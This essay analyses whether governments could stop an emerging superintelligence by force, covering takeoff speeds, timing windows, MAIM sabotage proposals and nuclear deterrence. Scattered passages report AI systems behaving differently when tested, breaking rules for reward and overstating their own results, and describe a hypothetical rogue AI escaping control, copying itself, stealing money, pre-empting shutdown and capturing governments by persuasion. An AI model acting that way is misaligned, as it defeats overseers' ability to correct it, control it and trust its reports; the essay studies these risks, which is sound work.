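# Whether governments could still stop an emerging superintelligence by force before it gains a decisive strategic advantage

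## What governments would have to do, and before what point

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, including research and strategy. Nobody has built one, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that some of the world's most powerful companies are already financing projects to do so. The fear is that whoever controls the first superintelligence, or the system itself if nobody controls it, would become stronger than every existing state.

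States have nuclear arsenals, missiles, cyber forces and police powers, while advanced AI runs on chips in large, fixed data centres that are visible in satellite images. A government with good missiles could therefore still wreck an AI project today. Whether it would recognise the need, decide to act and do so while it still can is a much harder question.

### Superintelligence, explosion, dominance

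In forecasts, superintelligence usually comes after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence might follow soon after AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that it could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice.

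How soon governments would have to act depends largely on whether there is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress once AI does most AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Running 10,000 copies would, on paper, provide the labour of a million researchers. Progress would not speed up a millionfold, since experiments still need chips and time, but even a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of AI development in a year. Small leads would then grow quickly. A rival six months behind at the start would reach the leader's starting point six months later, and by then the leader would have made five years' worth of progress at the old rate.

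Rendall and colleagues report that sceptics doubt the wider world would change so fast, because even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they have any effect. This objection applies more to economic growth and building weapons than to software, where an intelligence explosion would probably start.

A decisive strategic advantage, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), is a lead in power large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals and keep that position. How large the lead must be depends on the rivals. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a weapon that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. Dominating a rival can also be much harder than destroying it. A state that can ruin its enemy with nuclear weapons does not dominate that enemy if the enemy can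 ruin it in return. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which AI-made weapons let a state subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which also overturns the nuclear balance and is the only one of the two that is decisive in Bostrom's sense.

Bostrom also argued that an AI might use such an advantage where a human government would hold back. People are wary of betting everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks many restraints of this kind would not apply to an artificial system.

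In December 2026 AI is some way short of all this, though there are early signs of it. In October, Rendall and colleagues still called superintelligence a theoretical possibility, but they thought the first stages of the feedback loop had arguably begun because so much AI engineering now depends on coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision). In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have come down quickly since then. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived. Control of AI is also imperfect. Leading systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour in response, and some have knowingly broken rules in pursuit of reward. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence including official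 reports on a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the US leads China in advanced models by a matter of months, according to the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 (2026), in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心*.

### From a philosopher's book to Washington

The idea of destroying a rival's programme before it matures is as old as the atomic bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In his book, Bostrom applied the same reasoning to AI. Rendall and colleagues cite the book for the claim that states have gone to war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They cite it again when suggesting that a state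 would be most willing to risk war if a rival's leading AIs were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

This remained a topic for specialists for almost a decade, until *Time* magazine published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in March 2023. Yudkowsky (2023) called for a worldwide halt to large training runs (the long computations that produce new AI models), with no exception for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". "Rogue" here means that the data centre breaks the ban, whatever its AI is doing. Yudkowsky accepted that enforcement might carry some risk of nuclear war, but thought the risk worth running because he believed the alternative was human extinction.

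*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. MAIM needs no treaty because each state acts for its own survival, whereas Yudkowsky's airstrike enforces a rule that also binds the attacker. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, compares the two proposals. It also notes that the airstrike proposal assumes outsiders can watch AI progress closely enough to interrupt it while there is still time to prevent smarter-than-human systems. MAIM depends on a very similar assumption.

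By the end of 2025, military preemption was a regular part of Washington's arguments about AGI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) described a debate that ranged from a crash programme to build AGI to military preemption. In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two analysts at the RAND Corporation, proposed a middle course in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They advised the United States to make its AI industry resilient, so that it has less to fear from a rival that gets to AGI first. In August, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) included strikes on Chinese data centres in a list of options for the US government to study. About a week later, Wilkins (2026) reported the idea in the technology press under the headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*.

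### Preemptive and preventive attack

People in that debate use "preemption" loosely, as the Bush administration did in 2002 when it applied the word to almost any first strike. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, went back to the stricter usage. A preemptive attack forestalls an enemy action that the attacker believes is imminent. The attacker expects to fight in any case and would rather strike first than second. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example, and there are few others. A preventive attack aims to stop a future shift in power when no enemy action is imminent, because the attacker would rather fight now than later. Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 were both preventive. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually does not accept a preventive one.

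Almost every action proposed against a rival's AI project is preventive. The danger from a training run comes later, from what the finished system might be able to do and how its owner might choose to use it, so a government that bombed the data centre would be attacking a country that had not attacked anyone and perhaps had no plan to. RAND treats preventive and preemptive attacks as ends of a continuum, and an AI project could move from one towards the other. If a state were about to use a new AI-designed weapon, the case for preemption would be fairly ordinary, but by then the weapon might have taken away the other side's means of striking.

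These labels fit less neatly when the target is a rogue AI, meaning one that pursues its own ends against the will of those who made or run it. A government that cuts the power to a data centre on its own soil attacks no other state. But there can still be pressure to move first. Rendall and colleagues describe a standoff in which people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand, while the AI expects people to shut it down. Each side then has a reason to strike early, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

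### Two targets

A rival state's project and a rogue AI are vulnerable to different things. A missile strike on a large data centre where a rival state is training its next model would destroy chips the rival needs, and the mere threat of it may sway leaders who have cities and an economy to lose. The same strike would remove only one copy of an AI that has already copied itself to machines in several countries, and that AI would have no capital city to threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an escaped system that steals money online, as North Korea's hackers do, and spends it on more ambitious projects while its copies spread through scattered data centres.

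A government may be able to stop an AI that still runs in one company's building by getting a court order and sending police to switch off the power, particularly if the AI's makers want it stopped. This would not work against a project in another country, where the police have no authority.

One state's project might slip out of its makers' control and endanger every other state. A foreign government would then face an AI that threats might not deter, inside a country that could retaliate for a missile strike. But the host government, once it understood the situation, might also want the AI stopped, and could stop it far more easily. Foreign governments would therefore benefit greatly from knowing early whether a rival is deliberately pressing ahead or has lost control, though the two could look alike from outside for some time.

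### The timing condition

For force to work against either target, it has to work soon enough:

$$T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}} < W$$

$W$ is the window between the first sign that an AI could become dominant, whether or not anyone recognises it, and the point at which force can no longer stop it. $T_{\text{notice}}$ is the time from that sign until responsible officials believe it, $T_{\text{decide}}$ is the time from then until political leaders order an attack, and $T_{\text{act}}$ is the time from the order until the attack has had its effect, which may be long if the method is slow and covert. If, hypothetically, the window lasted six months, and intelligence agencies took three months to recognise the sign and leaders took two more to decide, the operation would have less than one month to succeed. If the window lasted three weeks, it would close before the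 same agencies had finished their assessment.

Governments would have to stop a rival state's project before that state could shield it or make any attack suicidal. They would have to stop a rogue AI before it spread to more places than anyone could find, or became capable enough to anticipate their every move. Rendall and colleagues think the only chance to stop such a system comes before it reaches superintelligence. A rogue AI could also do catastrophic harm without ever dominating anyone, so a government that waited for signs of dominance could miss the danger altogether.

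When a government could start to act depends on which warning sign it accepts as grounds for action, which is disputed. Hendrycks has proposed that governments should use sabotage once AI research is fully automated, with thousands of AIs designing their successors. He argues that this process would probably take months and that outsiders could detect it. MIRI replies that it might go too fast for anyone to identify and respond to, and that even if it took months, this would be about the last point at which a government could react. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, when advanced chips are manufactured or gathered in large numbers in data centres. That would give governments considerably more time, but they would have to act when the evidence is weakest, against buildings that look like ordinary commercial property. Leaders who doubt the evidence will take longer to decide, which would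 use up some of the extra time.

Being in time is not sufficient, since an attack also has to gain something worth its cost. Let $p$ be the chance that the project, left alone, ends in domination or disaster, $q$ the chance that an attack would prevent this, $H$ the harm at stake and $C$ the expected cost of attacking, including any war that follows. An attack is worth considering only if

$$p \cdot q \cdot H > C$$

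and no cheaper measure would do as well. RAND reaches much the same test by another road: the case for striking first grows with the certainty of the threat and with the advantage that the first blow would bring. Political costs count too, and they can outweigh a considerable military advantage, as they did when Israel chose not to strike Egypt first in October 1973.

Each of these quantities is unusually hard to estimate for AI. Even if $H$ is enormous, an attack may not be justified, because $C$ can also be enormous when the target has nuclear weapons. $q$ may be lower than it looks. MIRI expects sabotage to delay an AI programme without ending it, and a delay prevents disaster only if somebody uses the extra time well. If a rogue AI has many copies, destroying nine in ten of them might gain almost nothing.

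As time passes, $p$ also rises and $q$ falls. Early on, the chips sit in known buildings and nothing has spread, so an attack would have its best chance of working. But the project looks like dozens of harmless ones, and few leaders would put $p$ high enough to risk a war. A government needs a time when the evidence of danger is convincing and force still works, and there may not be one. There probably will be if going from the first automated AI researchers to superintelligence takes years, but if it takes weeks, leaders would have to act on the thin early evidence or lose the chance.

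## How long the window would last

The window covers two stretches of time. An AI first has to become far better than people at research and strategy, which it can do inside a data centre. The AI or its owner then has to turn that ability into protection from attack, for instance by building defences, moving chips where no missile can reach them, or gaining a hold over the people who would order a strike. Roughly,

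$$W \approx T_{\text{software}} + T_{\text{power}}$$

$T_{\text{software}}$ is the time from the first warning sign to superintelligence, and $T_{\text{power}}$ is the time from superintelligence to the point at which force would fail. Adding them overestimates the window if the two periods overlap, as they would if a state dug its bunkers while its AI was still improving. Most of the literature on takeoff speed concerns $T_{\text{software}}$, but a government with working missiles should care at least as much about $T_{\text{power}}$.

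### Takeoff speeds and head starts

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sorts takeoffs by how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. During a fast takeoff, a government could do only what it had prepared in advance. A slow one would leave time for several elections and the negotiation of a treaty. Whether governments could act in time is most uncertain for a moderate takeoff.

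Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. The researcher Katja Grace set out his reasoning in her reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 6*:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Effort rises once human-level AI attracts money and attention. It rises faster after what Bostrom calls the crossover, when the AI does most of the work of improving itself. If improvement gets no harder, progress must speed up.

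Grace was unconvinced, because many projects attract more effort without coming to rival the rest of the world, and Bostrom gave no figures to show why AI would be different. She also doubted that a human-level AI would find large reserves of unused hardware or unread text, since its makers would already have used them to get that far. Current practice supports her doubt. Developers train models on much of the internet, and on the largest clusters they can afford, long before anyone calls the result superhuman, so a takeoff lasting minutes would need some other untapped reserve.

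Takeoff speed also determines how much a lead matters. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) summarises the book's next chapter, in which Bostrom observes that the leaders of past technology races were typically a few months to a few years ahead. If takeoff lasts days, almost any such leader finishes before the runner-up starts. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time and keep one another in check. If its length is somewhere in between, the runner-up may have begun its own takeoff but still be too far behind to compete when the leader reaches superintelligence.

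The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected, in a guest contribution to Grace's post, that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them. A team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the world, which Christiano thought conceivable but unlikely. But budgets have grown a lot since 2014. By the same arithmetic, a company that spent $100 billion would need only a hundredfold jump, and a government that took over several such companies would need a smaller one.

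### Three feedback loops

Rendall and colleagues cite *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, 2025), which describes three ways AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, and the improved AI runs on the chips that already exist. In the chip-design loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which make more chips, which run more AI.

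These loops run at very different speeds. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time one cycle takes the generation time. It can be seconds for rewriting the "scaffold", the ordinary software that lets a model use tools. It is months for improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and could be decades for developing a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Software could therefore improve quickly while the hardware changes little.

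Whether it would do so is a matter of diminishing returns. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software and $C$ the amount of compute. The AI labour available for research is then $C \times A$, and a standard equation from growth economics becomes

$$\dot{A} = \delta\, C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

$\dot{A}$ is the rate at which efficiency rises and $\delta$ is a constant for research productivity. $\lambda$ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate more of each other's work. $\beta$ is higher when good ideas become hard to find more quickly. With compute fixed, the growth rate keeps rising only if $\lambda > \beta$. If $\lambda < \beta$, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last and the explosion dies out.

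The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues count among the strongest cases against an intelligence explosion, argues in effect that $\beta$ is large. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, so more and more AI researchers may be needed to keep progress steady. Thorstad also expects the slowest step in research to hold up the rest. Past data on algorithms do not settle the matter. 80,000 Hours acknowledges in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that returns may be too low for the software loop to sustain itself, but thinks there is a good chance that they are high enough.

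Ord adds a different kind of brake. When $\lambda > \beta$, the equation sends $A$ to infinity by a definite date, which makes a takeoff of days look natural. But the equation treats improvement as continuous, and real AI systems improve in steps. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI researchers running on the faster machines then need one year for the next doubling, half a year for the one after, and so on. The steps add up to four years, by which time speed is infinite. If $T_n$ is the length of the $n$th step and $A_n$ the capability after it, Ord proves that this kind of runaway happens only when

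$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad A_n \to \infty$$

Generation times would have to shrink quickly towards zero, and making each step bigger does not help. If each generation takes at least a month, an AI gets at most twelve rounds of improvement a year, however large each one is. Ord thinks a minimum time of this kind is very likely. He suggests that progress might accelerate while machines replace people in the process, settle into fast exponential growth, and finally level off.

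This is evidence against the fastest takeoffs, but it does little to rule out moderate ones. Ord warns that a tenfold speed-up would be dangerous even if the curve kept its present shape. According to 80,000 Hours, Davidson estimated in March 2025 that automated research would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. For the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasters asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no extra compute, and most said somewhat faster. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* reports that compounding such small gains gave the forecasters a takeoff to superintelligence of about a year. Both estimates come from people who already took an intelligence explosion seriously, and both depend on AI being able to do all of the research.

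### How much AI research AI does already

AI does a large and growing share of the engineering. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cites the evaluation group METR's measurements of how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. He gives about 30 seconds for the leading model of 2022, 4 minutes for 2023, 40 minutes for 2024, roughly 6 hours for 2025 and about 12 hours by spring 2026. Ord cautions that METR's tasks go up to only 16 hours. Even an unlimited score would show perfect reliability on a fairly narrow range of computer work, which is some way from being able to run a research programme.

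The companies' own accounts are mixed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how Sol carried out Luna's later training from a loosely worded request. OpenAI reported that its researchers' output of tokens (the units of text that models produce) more than doubled with GPT-5.6, although more text does not necessarily mean more discovery. Anthropic said in June that people there made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction, but that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement.

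In October, Epoch AI tested the missing ability more directly with InnovationEval, an evaluation of whether a model can rediscover a recent human invention it has never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run their own experiments, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and Epoch compared their improvement with that from the human method. According to the full report, published under the same title (Owen, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the technique, so their results cannot show whether they would have invented it.

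An earlier trial by CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, had similar results. Agents did all the engineering on two research questions with unpublished answers. The researchers who had worked on those questions scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026).

By late 2026, AI was helping to improve AI software, but people were still part of the process. AI could build and tune nearly anything a researcher described, but was much worse at working out what was worth building. The tests covered only one training technique and two research questions, and models have improved so fast that a result from October may not hold for long. They are better evidence that full automation had not yet arrived than that it was far off. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that started from the premise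 that AI had already become an integral part of research at the leading companies.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose two projects advance at today's pace, with one six months ahead. The leader reaches full automation of AI research, and its pace rises to $s$ times today's. The follower reaches the same point six months later and speeds up by the same factor. If $t$ is the time in years since the leader's breakthrough, the gap between them, counted in years of progress at today's pace, is

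$$G(t) = 0.5 + (s-1)\,t \quad \text{for } t \le 0.5$$

and it stays constant from then on. The last column of the table changes one assumption. It shows how far behind in calendar time the follower would be if both projects sped up on the same day, because the breakthrough leaked or somebody published it.

| Pace after automation | Gap after 3 months | Gap after 6 months | Follower's delay if both speed up at once |
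|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × today's | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 6 months |
| 4 × today's | 1.25 years | 2 years | about 6.5 weeks |
| 10 × today's | 2.75 years | 5 years | about 18 days |

A half-year gap is roughly the size of the American lead over China today, which has not let the United States dominate China. A two-year gap is large. In Clark's figures, it separates a model that managed four-minute tasks from one that managed six-hour tasks. If a two-year gap were enough for some decisive step, a leader at four times today's pace would need the full six months to open it, and one at ten times would need about two months. The table does not show how large a gap would be enough.

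*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) used history to estimate how large a lead a project would need. Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's picture of a gradual takeoff, "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He argued that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939, for example, would have been overwhelming in 1910. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage, and at 100 times faster, about four months should be enough. He thought spies and leaks would not speed up to match, so a secretive project could keep its lead. He put the chance that some project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive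 Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, had already questioned the common assumption that only a sudden jump could produce one.

A six-month lead is barely long enough to give a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo wrote that it would be worth 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, but his own multipliers give 5 to 50. For six months to be worth 30 years, progress would have to be 60 times faster than it was then.

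He later found a more serious mistake himself, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate down a slip road three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, representing discoveries open to everyone, the second car's delay shrinks. The last column of the table shows the extreme case. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought a single company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably get far enough ahead.

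For a government that has fallen behind, the leader's secrecy matters almost as much as its speed. A leader that keeps its methods secret could be years ahead in AI within months, whereas leaks may keep its lead from ever growing large enough to justify bombing.

### Why factories and weapons take longer

The gaps in the table are in AI software, and they would become gaps in military power only after somebody had built the hardware. Kokotajlo's own examples show this delay. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, but an admiral given perfect drawings of one in 1850 would still have needed ironworks, engines and years of construction. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still made its first bomb four years after the United States did.

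Chips are among the world's fastest-growing physical products, but software might advance far faster. New AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A software explosion that lasted six months would be over before the rate of chip deliveries had doubled once. Weapons production takes even longer to expand, because it needs specialised factories, test ranges and trained crews. Ord's argument about minimum generation times applies more strongly to weapons than to software, because concrete has to set and rockets have to fly before anyone learns whether a design works.

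This lag is the main reason to expect that states could still destroy a rival's data centres for some time after the rival's AI had surpassed every human strategist. Their existing missiles would still work unless the rival built large numbers of interceptors, moved its chips into deep shelters, or found a way to disarm its opponents first, which would be hard to do against a nuclear power. Even with flawless designs, a state would probably need at least a year to put up a new missile defence across its territory.

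AI would also shorten the lag that holds it back. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, which would be impossible if factories always took as long as they do now. Robots can work through the night, and AI could plan production better than any ministry. A state that saw an intelligence explosion coming could also start digging shelters early with ordinary engineering, so that much of $T_{\text{power}}$ had passed before its AI was superhuman. But physical work can't be sped up as much as software development, so the delay is more likely to shrink to about a year than to a week.

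### Dominance without an industrial base

All of this assumes that the leader must build a great deal before it is safe from attack. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons. The series treats each month of lead as important. If that advantage could come through cyberattack, persuasion or small but highly destructive weapons, $T_{\text{power}}$ might be close to zero.

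Cyberattacks already need little industrial capacity. In a controlled test reported by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. A far more capable system might break into the networks a government would use to order a strike. But finding flaws in software that an attacker can download and study is easier than disabling an enemy's forces on the first attempt. Two guests on a podcast episode presented by Luisa Rodriguez pointed out that nobody can rehearse a malware campaign on the real target, so an attacker could rarely be certain it would work. Even so, a cyberattack that delayed a strike by a month could be enough if the leader's defences were almost ready.

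Persuasion could also shorten the window, because whoever controls a government controls its factories and missiles. In his review, Kokotajlo imagines a corporation taking over the United States government through lobbying, activism "and maybe some skullduggery" rather than fighting it, probably after the corporation's own AIs have taken it over. Commenters on Grace's post discussed the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred men brought down empires of millions. Some objected that the Spaniards were helped by disease and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo replied years later that an AI would have local allies too. But nobody has shown that an AI can win over the leadership of a hostile state, and a government that already feared a rival's AI would be unusually suspicious of its advice.

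Forethought lists new weapons of mass destruction among the dangers of an intelligence explosion. New biological weapons might need only a laboratory, whereas a missile defence needs an industry. Such weapons would not give the project dominance alone, but they could close the window just as effectively by making an attack on it suicidal.

Christiano thought a firm that became economically dominant through AI was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start seizing other people's. He allowed that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict against a completely unprepared world, but he would have been surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI was in sight.

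A rival state looks more likely to take the industrial route, because the alternative would require its leaders to trust an untested cyberattack or influence campaign to hold off every missile at once. If the software takeoff takes one year, as in *AI 2027*, and hardware takes at least another, $W$ is about two years, or less if the rival began building early. Without the hardware year, $W$ is at most one year. Governments should not count on that extra year against a rogue AI, which has no territory to defend and may need only enough stolen computing time to keep running somewhere.

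## Whether nuclear arsenals would survive a rival's lead in AI

A state that pulled far ahead in AI would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. It could dominate them safely only by first removing their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy's first strike. Slow manufacturing seemed to give other governments perhaps a year to use force after a rival reached superintelligence, but much of that year depends on how hard it would be to disarm them. If a superintelligence could do so in weeks, they would lose their chance to use force almost as soon as the software was ready. If it can't be done at all, the leading state may never be entirely safe from force.

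### What a surviving arsenal protects

The political scientist James Fearon thinks AI will probably not undo the basic effects of nuclear weapons. He argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. His main example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a state would have been nearly helpless against a great power. Today its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, because it could destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army.

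Fearon compares past great-power conflicts to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a richer one. An AI boom that multiplied the leading country's economy would therefore not let that country march into a nuclear-armed rival's capital. But a surviving arsenal protects only what its owner would plausibly risk nuclear war over, and it does not stop anyone from training a better model.

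*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026) gives a world total of 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles. About 4,012 of these were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert. Russia and the United States own about 83% of the stockpiled warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put the Russian stockpile at perhaps 4,400, which leaves roughly 3,700 for the United States. China has about 620 and North Korea possibly 60.

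China's nuclear force is more exposed than its size suggests, because China keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from their missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had at most 34 deployed in January 2026. In a crisis, China could mount the warheads on its missiles and send its launchers into the countryside, so its force is most vulnerable to a surprise attack.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

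Strategists call an attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons a "splendid first strike". To carry one out, the state leading in AI would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher and destroy them at nearly the same moment as the missile silos. Silos stay in one place, but a state that sees an attack coming can launch the missiles in its silos before the enemy's warheads land.

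Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examined whether a lead in AI could let a country destroy a rival's nuclear arsenal in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The end of mutual assured destruction?*, and discussed the question in detail on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to target. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and the oceans are getting noisier as shipping increases. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might help by combining faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, which produce far more data than human analysts could sift. Hendrycks and colleagues call the possible result a "transparent ocean".

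Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a state with a large AI lead could endanger a rival's nuclear deterrent by the mid-2030s. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he writes that large constellations of radar satellites could detect the wakes of moving submarines, and that lasers in orbit might detect even stationary ones in clear weather. These sensors would detect submarines only intermittently, so to follow one continuously, the leading state would also need large numbers of underwater drones, which still struggle to operate by themselves.

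A navy can respond without equally good AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that it could jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China could also keep their submarines close to home and guard them there. Fearon relays a suggestion to station submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy vessel could follow. The country leading in AI would have to defeat all of these measures every time, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

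New submarines take a long time to build. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), work on the first of the American Columbia class formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the searchers would have gained a century of progress at the earlier pace, and the last of the twelve Columbia submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. This is a thought experiment, and a rival would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea. But it shows that a navy could not rely on its next class of submarine to offset such gains in detection.

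Mobile launchers seem easier for AI to find. They are large trucks on land, and China has driven many of them through Beijing in parades, where anyone could photograph them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that AI trained on such images could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and therefore bombard. But crews have cheap defences, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoy trucks, driving faster and moving under cloud. In a crisis, a state might also shoot down the satellites that watch its launchers.

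The Cold War suggests that one side can hold the advantage in these contests for years. The US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even so, Winter-Levy says, the Americans never came close to being able to carry out a splendid first strike.

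### Missile defence and cheap interceptors

If the leader could shoot down the missiles that survived its first strike, it would not have to find every launcher. Its defences would have to detect the launches, track possibly hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, separate warheads from decoys and hit the right objects in under half an hour. Software can help with tracking and sorting, but the leader also needs many interceptors, which at present cost more than their targets. SIPRI cites an estimate of $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome, the missile-defence system planned by the Trump administration. Winter-Levy mentions a figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

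Aschenbrenner expects an industrial explosion to overcome nuclear deterrence. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he imagines robot factories building thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, and a military advantage that would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Building 2,000 interceptors for each of 300 missiles would mean building 600,000. These would cost $6 trillion at $10 million each, but only $60 billion at $100,000 each, which a large state could easily afford.

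Much depends on how far the price of interceptors falls. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so defence costs more than attack. He then supposes that the interceptor costs only $100,000, which would make defence cheaper but would require a hundredfold fall. A tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, and decoys would still be cheaper than either.

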